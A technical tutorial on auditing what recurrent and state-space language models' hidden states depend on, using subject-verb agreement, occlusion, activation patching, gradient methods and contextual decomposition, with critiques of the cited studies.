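# Auditing whether a sequence model's hidden states depend on the intended inputs

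## What the audit asks and how a sequence model carries its input forward

In "The keys on the table are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural. A language model, a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next word, can rank "are" above "is" for the intended reason, which is that its internal state after "The keys on the table" still records that "keys" is plural. It can also rank "are" first because plural verbs are common in its training data, in which case it would do the same after "The key on the table".

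Auditing a model's hidden states means finding out what the model used to reach its answers. A sequence model takes in its inputs one after another (words, sensor readings, video frames) and compresses them into a vector of numbers, the hidden state, which it carries forward and uses to compute its answers. The intended input is the part of the input that should determine the state or the answer according to the task's specification. When the task is to choose a verb that agrees with "keys", the intended input is the grammatical number of "keys". A spurious feature is a part of the input that predicts the answer in the training data but should not determine it, such as the grammatical number of the most recent noun. Researchers call a model that gets its right answers from spurious features a Clever Hans, after the horse that seemed to do sums but was watching its questioner. A model may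 also rely on how common plural verbs are in general. That information is stored in its weights rather than in the input, so an audit must allow for the possibility that an answer depends on no particular word.

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, use the sentence to illustrate a test that goes back to *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016). Linzen and his co-authors trained a small recurrent network to read a sentence up to its verb and predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It erred in 0.83% of cases. The same kind of network, trained only on the common nouns of each sentence, in order, erred in only 4.2%. So around 95% of English agreement can be predicted with almost no information about grammar.

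The two networks performed differently on sentences with a distractor noun, which is a noun between subject and verb that differs from the subject in number, like "table" in "The keys on the table are". When the last noun before the verb was a distractor, the full network erred in about 6% of cases and the nouns-only network in 46%. A rule of agreeing with the last noun would have failed every time, so the full network was evidently doing something else. We can't tell what from the error rates alone, since other simple rules can also produce correct answers. For example, agreeing with the first noun gives the right verb in "The keys on the table are".

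Word counts are no safer a guide to how a network reaches its answer. The network that Jumelet and colleagues studied defaulted to singular verbs, even though the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as frequent in its training text. (Only 32% of the subjects in the corpus of Linzen and colleagues are plural, but an English plural verb usually looks the same as the infinitive, which raises its count.) Jumelet and colleagues found this default by contextual decomposition, which splits each state into a part due to chosen words and a remainder. Plural verbs drew heavily on the subject, while singular verbs drew much of their support from the network's fixed bias terms. So this network's "are" after "The keys on the table" does depend on "keys", but its correct "is" after "The key on the table" may come from the default rather than from "key".

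### The update of the state

Every recurrent model has the form

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state after reading it, and $F$ is the same function with the same weights at every step. If the model has no other memory, whatever it retains of "keys" by the time it reaches the verb has passed through every state in between.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the recurrent model on which researchers developed most of the older audit methods. It carries a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, as its longer-lasting memory. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, write its update as

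$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $V$ and the biases $b$ are learned, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first three vectors are gates. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each entry of the old cell state is kept, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate content $g_t$ is added to the cell. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state, which the next layer or the final prediction uses as input.

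Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, observed this mechanism in subject-verb agreement. They examined the same LSTM as Jumelet and colleagues, with two layers of 650 units, and found one unit that stores a singular subject over long distances and another that stores a plural subject. In the singular unit, roughly, the forget gate closes at the subject and clears the old content. If the subject is singular, the input gate opens and lets the candidate write a value. Over the next words the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so a distractor noun cannot overwrite the stored value. The output gate opens just before the verb. The recorded gate values followed this scheme, except that the input gate did not close fully on the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the delay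 helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, use a plainer update:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t.$$

The new state is linear in the old one, with no tanh in between. In most earlier state-space layers $A$ and $B$ were constants, but in Mamba they depend on the current input. The layer computes a positive step size $\Delta_t$ from the input, sets $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, and scales the write term by $\Delta_t$ as well (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024, *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*). The step size acts as both a forget gate and an input gate. Because the learned $A$ is negative in Mamba, a large step size erases most of the old state and writes the present input strongly, while a step size near zero leaves the old state nearly unchanged and writes almost none of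 the input.

### Writing and gating

Starting from a zero state and substituting the update into itself gives

$$h_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \left(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{i+1}\right) B_i x_i .$$

Each input $x_i$ appears once as content, through $B_i x_i$. In a model like Mamba, it also sets $A_i$, which multiplies the content of every earlier input. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Mamba-2, where $A_t$ is a single number $a_t$ for each group of channels. The second input's contribution to the fourth output is multiplied by $a_3 a_4$, which depends only on the third and fourth inputs.

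An audit that scores words only by what they write to the state can miss words that erase earlier content. Suppose the state is a single number. "Keys" writes +1 for plural, "on" and "the" change nothing, and "table" keeps 0.9 of the state and writes −0.1. The state is then 0.8, still clearly plural. If we replace "table" with a word that writes nothing and keeps only 0.2 of the state, the state falls to 0.2. The new word would score zero, although it erased four fifths of what "keys" had left in the state.

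In an LSTM the two roles are harder to separate, because the gates depend on the previous state as well as the current input, so "keys" can affect whether "table" adds anything to the cell state. When Murdoch and colleagues expand the product $i_t \odot g_t$, they get terms in which one word supplies the gate and another the content, and arithmetic doesn't determine which word should get the credit. A deep state-space model has a similar problem, since from the second layer on its "current input" is already a mixture of earlier words.

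Gates bring a further difficulty because they can saturate. A sigmoid or tanh unit is saturated when it is so near its limit that small changes to its input barely change its output. A forget gate whose sigmoid receives the value 5 keeps 0.993 of the cell's value. If the input drops to 4, the gate still keeps 0.982, but at −5 it keeps only 0.007. The sigmoid's slope is about 0.007 at 5, compared with 0.25 at its midpoint. The scheme that Lakretz and colleagues describe needs saturated gates, with values close to 0 and 1. A test that makes small changes is therefore apt to register little where long-range storage works well, even though swapping a whole word might have a large effect.

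### Recurrent layers in current models

All of this applies beyond the LSTMs of 2016 to 2019, because many recent large language models are hybrids that combine ordinary attention layers with recurrent layers. The attention layers store a separate entry for every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) and look entries up directly, while the recurrent layers have a fixed-size state. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, describe Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which has three recurrent layers for each attention layer, and IBM's Granite 4.0-H, in which 4 of 40 layers use attention and the rest are Mamba-2. They also list Nvidia's Nemotron-H and Kimi Linear. According to Kahawatungu's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026), a news report, the 30-billion-parameter model that Nvidia released in August 2026 also interleaves Mamba-2 with a few attention layers. But Tan and colleagues record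 that the Chinese developer MiniMax went from a recurrent hybrid back to full attention. They class 17 of 27 model releases from 2026 as hybrids, but that count includes models that only alternate local with global attention and have no recurrent state.

### Three questions about one state

"The state depends on the subject" needs a comparison before it means anything. Take an input sequence, a position $i$ and a stated set $S$ of alternatives for $x_i$. The state $h_t$ depends on $x_i$, relative to $S$, if for some $a$ in $S$

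$$h_t(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},a,x_{i+1},\dots,x_t) \neq h_t(x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

The choice of $S$ determines what the audit tests. Replacing "keys" with "key" tests for number, and replacing it with "cups" tests for the identity of the noun, while replacing it with a blank gives the model input that isn't English. Lakretz and colleagues built their sentences for such comparisons, crossing singular and plural subjects with singular and plural nouns in the distractor position ("the boy near the car", "the boys near the car" and so on), with 600 sentences per combination. Taken literally, the definition is also too easy to satisfy, because almost any swap will change some decimal place in a vector of 650 numbers. An auditor has to set a threshold or watch only the directions of the state that affect the output.

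A state can contain information about an input without changing when that input changes. The usual test for such information is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property out of the state. Suppose the subject and the last noun agree in number in most of the probe's sentences. The probe can then guess the subject's number well above chance from a state that holds only the last noun's number, even though changing the subject from "keys" to "key" would not change the state.

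Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe on the network's cell activity at the subject, leaving out the two long-range number units, and then applied it at each later word of sentences with a distractor. For several words it recovered the subject's number. Around the distractor its score fell to zero, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, so it was almost always wrong, because the remaining units had switched to the number of the latest noun. If the test had stopped a few words earlier, its results would have wrongly suggested that these units remember the subject's number. The two long-range units kept the right number throughout, and they affected the network's prediction of the verb. Holding the plural unit at zero reduced accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular distractor from 92% to 48%, about the level of guessing.

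A state can also change without affecting the output. Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. For two prompts that differed only in the word asked about, they copied the recurrent state of one block of three layers from the first prompt into the second. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question. The states of two earlier blocks also changed with the question, but copying them never had this effect.

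Results from the same block show why one kind of intervention is not enough. When Zeng and colleagues removed the block's contribution entirely, accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers recovered the answer by another path. Removal tests whether the model can do without a component, while the copying test checks whether the component's content affects the answer when it is present. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is much smaller and has less redundancy, removing the corresponding block reduced accuracy to 13%.

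### The steps of an audit

With these distinctions in place, an audit can run in five steps.

1. Name the intended input and the unintended ones that could produce the same answer. For the running example the intended input is the number of "keys"; the rivals are the number of "table", a habit of agreeing with the first noun, and a default built into the weights. Some rivals need sentences of their own. "In the drawer the keys are" separates the subject from the first noun.

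2. Choose the state and the output that matter. The state right after "keys" will hold its number almost trivially. The state after "table" is the one from which the verb follows, and a suitable output is the difference between the model's scores for "are" and "is".

3. Score the inputs. An attribution method assigns each word a number for its contribution to that state or output. The scores are hypotheses, since each method has its own way of dealing with gates and saturation.

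4. Check the scores by intervention. Swap "keys" for "key" and "table" for "tables", or copy the state from one sentence into the other, and see whether the verb follows the word that scored high.

5. State the verdict together with its limits: which network, which sentences, which alternatives. These can decide the result. Disabling the singular unit cost the network of Lakretz and colleagues 33 percentage points on constructed sentences with a singular subject and a plural distractor, and less than 10 on the natural sentences of Linzen and colleagues, where an auditor could easily have passed it over. Their agreement tests also left out subjects separated from the verb by a relative clause ("the keys that the man holds are"), so the verdict on the two units does not extend to those.

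## Changing the input by hand and by derivative

An auditor can score a word without a theory of the network's inner workings, by changing the word and measuring what changes later. One way is to replace the word with another word or a blank and run the network again. Another is to take a derivative, which gives the rate at which the state would change if the word's embedding, the vector that represents the word to the network, moved slightly. Derivatives take much less computation, since one calculation covers every word, but when gates are saturated, derivatives can miss effects that replacing a word would reveal.

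### Removing a word

Occlusion blanks one input and measures the difference. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, write the score of input $x_i$ as

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x_{|x_i=0}),$$

where $f$ is the network's score for one answer and the second term is the same score with the embedding of word $i$ set to zero. They also use a variant with probabilities in place of scores. For an audit of a hidden state, $f$ can be any number that follows from $h_t$. In the running example a good choice is the score of "are" minus the score of "is".

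Changing each word of a $T$-word sentence in turn takes $T$ forward passes on top of the original one, so the work grows with $T^2$. In a recurrent network, changing word $i$ leaves the earlier states the same, so the new run can start at word $i$. For 20 words, this takes 210 state updates instead of 400.

If $R_i$ is not zero, the output depends on $x_i$ relative to a set of alternatives that contains only the blank. How informative this is depends on how the network processes a blank. An LSTM given a zero vector still computes every gate from the biases and the previous state, and it may well overwrite part of the cell. No word in training had this embedding, so the network was never trained to respond to it. Arras and colleagues suspect that this "out-of-sample" effect explains occlusion's unreliable scores on a small subtraction task, where the network had always received two numbers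 and occlusion removed one. Deleting the word does not solve the problem, since it can leave ungrammatical input such as "The on the table", and they cite an agreement experiment by Poerner and co-workers in which deletion gave worse results than blanking.

### Swapping one word for another

A matched pair avoids the blank. The auditor runs the network on two ordinary sentences that differ in one word and takes

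$$D = f(\text{The keys on the table}) - f(\text{The key on the table}).$$

This takes two forward passes per pair. A nonzero $D$ proves that the output depends on whether the subject is "keys" or "key" in this sentence, but not that grammatical number is the reason, because the two words also differ in spelling and frequency.

Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBase*, a software system for testing hypotheses about hidden units, add a control for this. Suppose some units appear to detect coordinating conjunctions. In "He watched Rick and Morty", the tester replaces "and" once with "or", which keeps the property, and once with "chicken", which changes it. The changes in activation are

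$$\Delta^b = \mathrm{act}(\text{or}) - \mathrm{act}(\text{and}), \qquad \Delta^t = \mathrm{act}(\text{chicken}) - \mathrm{act}(\text{and}).$$

The null hypothesis is that, across many sentences and replacements, $\Delta^b$ and $\Delta^t$ come from the same distribution. If the units track conjunctions, the two sets of changes should separate. Sellam and colleagues measure this separation with a silhouette score, which compares distances within each set to distances between the sets.

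The same control can be applied to agreement by replacing "keys" with "cups" as well as with "key". A state that holds the subject's number should change much more for "key" than for "cups". Sellam and colleagues compare activations at the replaced word itself, but an audit of memory has to compare them several words later, after "table".

### Moving a state between runs

A matched pair connects a word to an output, but the connection might not run through the state under audit. The copying test that Zeng and colleagues ran on Qwen3.5 checks this. It is a case of state replacement, which researchers usually call activation patching. The auditor runs the network on "The keys on the table" (the donor) and on "The key on the table" (the recipient) and stores the states. The recipient then runs again, with one of its states overwritten by the donor's state from the same place. *Do Vision-Language-Action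 Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) gives the effect at layer $\ell$ as

$$AcP(\ell) = M(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}) - M(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}),$$

where $M$ is a measure of the output, "clean" means the donor and "corrupt" the recipient. *Refit the Probe* (2026) divides the same difference by the whole gap between the two runs:

$$r = \frac{f_{\text{patched}} - f_{\text{corrupt}}}{f_{\text{clean}} - f_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

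At $r = 0$ the replacement had no effect, and at $r = 1$ it moved the recipient's output all the way to the donor's. After the two runs that fill the store, each pair of layer and position needs one more forward pass, so a model with 24 layers and a 20-word input needs 480 more passes.

A positive result shows that the content of this state affects the output. If donor and recipient differ in a single word, every difference between their states comes from that word, so the result also shows that the state carries some effect of the word forward. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) cautions that the recipient should produce what the donor's state would lead to, not just perform worse, and that replacing a whole state may carry over several properties at once. To isolate grammatical number, an auditor can insert the state from "The cups on the table" into the run on "The key on the table"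 and check whether the next verb becomes plural.

Some replacements succeed by construction. In a recurrent network with one layer, only the state carries information from earlier words to later ones, so overwriting all of it (both $h$ and $c$ in an LSTM) reproduces the donor's output, provided the same words follow. *Refit the Probe* includes such a case as a check on its method, using Mamba-130M fine-tuned on parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even) and on matching two types of brackets. Replacing the last layer's output at the position where the model answers necessarily gives $r = 1$. Replacing the output one layer earlier recovers 97.5% of the gap on parity and 98.4% on brackets, with the recipient's history still corrupted, so that output is nearly sufficient for the answer. But only one block of the network follows this point, and the test replaces a layer's output rather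 than its recurrent state, so it provides little evidence about how the model remembered the history.

Moving part of a state is more informative. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a test that copies groups of dimensions in Mamba from one input's run to another's and, separately, sets them to zero. Groups found with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a few active features, scored 0.72 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. Groups found with probes scored 0.55 and 0.42. The paper concludes that no single group is enough and that several groups together produce the behaviour.

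Models with attention layers need more than one state replaced, because later positions can use attention to bypass a single overwritten state. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes "prefix patching", which replaces every hidden representation up to a chosen position in one layer. For hybrid models, the equivalent would be replacing the recurrent state and the stored attention entries together.

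### What a score of zero leaves open

Occlusion can miss inputs that affect a state when either input alone is enough to produce it. Suppose a state is the larger of two inputs, $h = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and both equal 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves $h$ at 1, so occlusion scores both at zero, although setting both to 0 lowers $h$ to 0. English often has this kind of redundancy. In "These keys on the table", both "these" and "keys" mark the plural, so a network that could use either word would still rank "are" first if one of them were removed.

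Occlusion makes the opposite error with $h = \min(x_1, x_2)$. Removing either input takes $h$ from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the output. Occlusion scores therefore can't be read as each input's share of the output.

The zeros in the first example are correct for the change that was tested, since replacing $x_1$ with a blank does not affect $h$ when the other input is held at 1. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network ignores $x_1$, because replacing it with 2 would have changed $h$ to 2, and removing it from the pair (1, 0) would have changed $h$ to 0.

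This asymmetry follows from the definition of dependence. If one replacement changes the hidden state, the state depends on the replaced input for every set of alternatives $S$ that contains that replacement. Independence requires that no alternative in $S$ change the state, so a difference of zero for one alternative rules out an effect only for that alternative in that sentence.

An auditor can catch backups, words that carry the same information, by removing them together. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words, which is few enough to test, but 1,048,575 non-empty sets of words, which is usually too many. It's more practical to choose the groups from a hypothesis, for example every word that marks the subject as plural, and remove each group in a single pass.

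To avoid blanking a word with a zero vector, the auditor can replace it with words drawn from a corpus. With 50 draws for each position or pair of positions, a 20-word input takes 1,000 passes for single words and 9,500 for all pairs. If none of 50 independent draws changes the state by more than the chosen threshold, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 6% of such replacements would. This bound is useful, but it doesn't prove that the state is independent of the replaced words.

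How the auditor draws the replacements matters too. Words that fit the rest of the sentence keep the input realistic, but they tend to restore the information the auditor removed. For example, nearly every noun that fits "These ___ on the table" is plural. Words drawn without regard to the sentence avoid this, but they make the input somewhat unnatural again, as the blank did. Resampling one position at a time still misses backups. In the example with the maximum, drawing a new $x_1$ from 0 and 1 never changes $h$ while $x_2$ stays at 1, but drawing both sets $h$ to 0 a quarter of the time.

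### Derivatives along the sequence

For small changes, the chain rule of calculus follows an input through every later step:

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_i} = J_t\, J_{t-1} \cdots J_{i+1}\, \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_i}, \qquad J_k = \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}.$$

Each $J_k$ is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every entry of one state with respect to every entry of the previous state. For an LSTM, $h_k$ must here include both the hidden state and the cell state.

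In practice, the software computes the derivative of a single output number $f$ with respect to every word in one forward and one backward pass, without multiplying these matrices out. Arras and colleagues therefore count about $2T$ steps, compared with $T^2$ for occlusion. The full Jacobian of a 650-unit state would take 650 backward passes.

A nonzero derivative proves that the hidden state depends on the input, but only for embeddings very close to the original, and no other word has an embedding that close. The auditor wants to know how replacing "keys" with "key" changes the hidden state. The derivative approximates that change well only if the network is almost linear between the two embeddings.

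The most direct path through an LSTM runs along the cell. If we hold the gates fixed, whatever the LSTM wrote into the cell at word $i$ reaches step $t$ multiplied by the product of the forget gates on the way. With a forget gate of 0.9 at every step, $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ of the signal is left after 20 steps and about 0.00003 after 100. With 0.99, about 0.82 is left after 20 steps and 0.37 after 100. A small difference in the forget gate therefore determines whether the cell retains much of the signal over 100 steps.

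The small derivative here reflects real forgetting, because a large change in what the cell stored would shrink by the same factor. But the remaining 0.12 of the signal can still determine the model's answer if nothing else in the cell interferes with it and the output weights are large.

Saturated gates can keep derivatives from shrinking along this path. *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab, 2021) analyses networks with random weights and an update gate that sets how fast each unit changes. As the gate becomes more like a switch, more eigenvalues of the Jacobian gather near zero. In the paper's continuous-time model, a small disturbance neither grows nor fades along a direction whose eigenvalue is zero. In the limit of a perfect switch, the share of eigenvalues at zero equals the share of closed gates. A closed update gate corresponds to an LSTM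 cell with its forget gate at 1 and its input gate at 0, which passes derivatives on undiminished.

In a gated network, the derivative captures very little of the influence that words have by holding a saturated gate open, even though replacing those words might close the gate and erase the cell's contents.

### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

The simplest score from derivatives is the size of the gradient, either $|\partial f/\partial x_i|$ or its square. It measures how sensitive the output is to a word, and it has no sign, so a word that argues for "are" and one that argues against it can score the same. Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the input's own value,

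$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, x_i,$$

and for a whole word adds this up over the entries of the embedding. The product is an estimate of occlusion. It takes the slope at the actual input and follows it in a straight line down to zero. Where $f$ is linear in $x_i$ the estimate is exact.

A saturated unit is far from linear, so gradient times input can greatly underestimate the effect of removing an input. For $f(x) = \tanh(x)$ at $x = 3$, the output is 0.995 and the slope is about 0.01, so gradient times input gives about 0.03. Setting the input to 0 reduces the output from 0.995 to 0. The score is therefore too small by a factor of more than 30, even though this input alone determines the output.

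Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, repair this case by averaging the derivative along a path. The auditor chooses a baseline $x'$, usually all zeros, and moves in a straight line from there to the actual input:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

For the saturated unit, the integral covers both the steep and flat parts of the curve and gives 0.995. The scores of all inputs always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so unlike occlusion scores, they divide up a total. The method needs one forward and one backward pass for each point on the path. Five evenly spaced points are enough for the tanh. A deep network needs more, and the auditor can check whether there were enough by comparing the sum of the scores with $f(x) - f(x')$.

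Redundancy remains a problem. Let $h = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 0.9 and a baseline of zero. As the inputs rise from the baseline, $x_1$ is always larger, so it receives all the credit and $x_2$ scores zero, even though $x_2$ would keep $h$ at 0.9 if $x_1$ were removed. The difficulty with blanks also returns, and it is worse here because the network was never trained on any of the points between the blank and the word.

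If an auditor uses "key" as the baseline for "keys" and changes no other word, the integral must equal the difference in the measured value between the two sentences, which two forward passes give directly. Integrated gradients is worth the extra computation when many inputs change together and the auditor wants to divide the effect among them. Arras and colleagues left it out of their comparison because two earlier studies had found it inferior on recurrent networks.

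### Vanishing saliency in LSTMs

A saliency map shows the size of the gradient for every input at every time step. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argued that for LSTMs such maps fade towards the start of the sequence, wherever the important inputs are. Their derivation expands the step derivative and drops the terms that contain recurrent weight matrices, on the grounds that these vanish over many steps if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is below 1. What remains is

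$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot \big(1 - \tanh^2(c_t)\big) \odot f_t .$$

They conclude that the forget gate controls how much saliency survives. This is right for the cell path, but the formula overstates the decay. It multiplies by the output gate and the slope of the tanh at every step, whereas the cell passes its content on directly and those two factors apply only once, when the network reads the cell. With $f = o = 0.9$ and a tanh slope of 0.75, the formula leaves 0.00005 of the signal after twenty steps, while the direct path leaves 0.08.

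The experiments don't rest on the derivation. Ismail and colleagues made sequences of 100 time steps with 100 features each, all random noise, and added a block of ones to certain features for one class and subtracted it for the other. The block covered the first 30 steps, the 40 in the middle or the last 30. They then measured the overlap between the saliency map and the input values, on a scale from 0 to 1. (The noise counts in this comparison too, so even a perfect map would fall short of 1.)

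| Position of the block | LSTM accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 steps | 53.4% | 0.000 |
| Middle 40 steps | 98.6% | 0.000 |
| Last 30 steps | 100% | 0.019 |

The result for the early block proves little. The network's accuracy was 53.4%, close to chance for two classes, so it had mostly failed to use the block, and a map that shows nothing there may be accurate. The result for the middle block is more informative. Only the block carries information about the class, so a network that is right 98.6% of the time must depend on it, yet the map had no measurable overlap with it. The same mismatch appears at the early position with a variant of the LSTM that takes each unit's maximum over all time steps, which reached 99.9% accuracy there with an overlap of 0.002.

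A second test used fMRI recordings, and the task was to tell what a person was doing in the scanner. Each recording ended with a rest period. Networks trained on the rest periods alone performed at chance, which confirmed that those steps hold no useful information. Yet more than 70% of the features that the LSTM's gradients ranked in the top tenth came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing features chosen using a different network's gradients lowered it by 6%. Removing inputs therefore revealed that the LSTM depended on features its own gradients had ranked low.

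Ismail and colleagues proposed a different network as a remedy, an LSTM that at each step reads a weighted mixture of all inputs so far. This gives gradients a short route to early inputs, and the overlap rose to between 0.10 and 0.12 on the three block positions. As an audit method it is limited because it explains a newly built network, not the one already in use. Ismail and colleagues also tested only plain gradients, which they took to represent more complex gradient methods. Some of those methods, such as averaging gradients along a path, might well have done better.

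### Influence scores for state-space models

The same fading also occurs in models with no tanh in the state update. In *X-VMAMBA*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) studied versions of Mamba that classify images by reading them as a sequence of patches. They first scored each patch by the norm of $A_L \cdots A_{k+1}B_k$, the matrix that carries input $k$ into the final state. Because the state matrices are stable, the product shrinks with distance, and the heatmaps mainly highlighted the corners of the image, where the scanning paths start and end. Mabrok and Zafari call this "vanishing influence" and attribute it to measuring each patch's effect on the final state, when their classifier instead averages the layer's outputs $y_j = C_j h_j$ over all positions.

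They therefore add up an input's effect on every output from its own position onwards. In the notation of the earlier equations, the score is

$$I(k) = \|C_k B_k\| + \sum_{j=k+1}^{L} \big\| C_j A_j A_{j-1}\cdots A_{k+1} B_k \big\| .$$

The first term is the effect on the output at the same position, and each term in the sum is the effect on the output at a later position. A single backward sweep through the sequence computes all the scores.

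Adding up the outputs removes the bias towards late inputs, but it can introduce a bias towards early ones. Let the state be a single number with $A = 0.9$ and $B = C = 1$ throughout, and let the sequence have 100 positions. The layer treats all inputs identically, but the first scores about 10 and the last scores 1 because more outputs come after the first. This may be fair for a classifier that averages its outputs, and averaging over four scanning directions, as Mabrok and Zafari do, reduces the bias. An audit of agreement concerns only the output used to predict the verb. The effect of "keys" on the outputs at "on" and "the" then matters only to the extent that later layers use it.

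The second score comes from control theory, which studies how far inputs can steer the state of a system. Its standard measure is the controllability Gramian,

$$W = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} A^t B B^{\top} (A^{\top})^t ,$$

a matrix whose large eigenvalues mark directions in which inputs move the state easily. If $A$ is diagonal with entries $a_i$, as in Mamba, the sum has a closed form. Mabrok and Zafari compute it separately at each position $k$ and weight it by how strongly the output reads each state dimension:

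$$W_i(k) = \frac{\|B_i(k)\|^2}{1 - a_i(k)^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad s(k) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{i} C_i(k)^2\, W_i(k),$$

where $D$ is the number of channels and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An input scores high if it writes strongly, if the state decays slowly and if the output reads that part of the state. Going from $a = 0.9$ to $a = 0.99$ raises the fraction from about 5 to about 50 for the same $B$.

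The closed form assumes that $a_i(k)$ applies at every position after $k$. In Mamba, the words after "keys" determine how long its number stays in the state, but the Gramian score of "keys" doesn't depend on them, so the score would be the same whether the next word preserved the state or erased it.

The Jacobian score includes the later decay but leaves out the effect of an input on the coefficients. Because the formula treats $A$, $B$ and $C$ as constants, the score misses what a word erases from the state, as does any score that counts only what the word writes to it. Mabrok and Zafari call their approach "faithful by construction", but for Mamba that holds only with the coefficients frozen at their current values, and a different word would change them. They do name other limits: the scores don't extend beyond a single layer, leave out the nonlinear operations between layers and don't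 combine into one score from input to answer.

*X-VMAMBA* tests only the Jacobian score experimentally. Mabrok and Zafari trained MedMamba, an image classifier, on mammograms, photographs of skin lesions and microscope images of blood cells, then drew heatmaps of the score for the first three layers. The maps were diffuse in the first layer and by the third had narrowed to regions such as the border of a lesion, which the researchers interpret as clinically meaningful. They did not blank the high-scoring patches to see whether the diagnosis changed, so the match with medical practice is a visual impression.

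A week later, Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, applied the Jacobian score to three Mamba language models, one with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion that differ in their training data. Their version takes absolute values of the coefficients before summing them, so effects of opposite sign no longer cancel. If a word raises the output by 1 through one state dimension and lowers it by 1 through another, its net effect is zero but its score is 2. The printed algorithm also uses $B$ without the step size that scales what Mamba writes to its state, so a word that the model almost skips can still score high.

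Six experiments varied the sampling temperature, the type of prompt, the type of word, the layer, the position of key information and the amount of noise in the prompt. Layers in the last third scored 6 to 11 times higher than layers in the first third. The two large models had higher mean scores than the small one (214 and 292, compared with 127, on reasoning prompts). Mabrok and Zafari infer that influence grows with the logarithm of the parameter count, but three models of two sizes can't establish a scaling law. The two large models' scores also differ by 78, almost as much as the difference of 87 between the small model and the nearer large one.

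Words in the prompt scored higher than words the model generated after it, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model correctly treats the prompt as the main driver of its output. But the score sums over later outputs, so prompt words would tend to score higher anyway because they come first. The paper also contradicts itself on word types. Its results section reports that content words scored above function words in all three models, while its abstract reports this for only one of the large models. In the noise experiment, Mabrok and Zafari added typos to the prompts but recorded only how the influence score changed, not how the output changed, so even this test doesn't compare the score with the effect of changing a word.

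## Splitting an LSTM's state into the part due to chosen words and the rest

Contextual decomposition relies on the LSTM's own equations, unlike occlusion and derivatives, which work on almost any network. For example, it runs the network on "The keys on the table" and at every step divides each entry of the state into a part due to "keys" and a part due to everything else. The two parts always add up to the original state, so the network's output stays the same. Dividing the state is difficult because an LSTM passes sums through a sigmoid or tanh and then multiplies the results together.

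### Cell decomposition

The method grew out of a simpler one. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, started from the cell state as a sum over the words read so far:

$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} e_j, \qquad e_j = f_T \odot f_{T-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{j+1} \odot i_j \odot g_j .$$

Here $e_j$ is what the LSTM wrote at word $j$, reduced by every later forget gate. The network's scores for its possible answers are $W h_T = W(o_T \odot \tanh(c_T))$, where $W$ holds the output weights. To divide a score among the words, Murdoch and Szlam therefore had to divide the tanh of a sum. They added the $e_j$ one at a time in reading order and credited each word with the resulting change:

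$$s_j = W\Big(o_T \odot \big[\tanh(e_1 + \cdots + e_j) - \tanh(e_1 + \cdots + e_{j-1})\big]\Big).$$

This is a telescoping sum. When we add up the $s_j$, everything cancels except $W h_T$.

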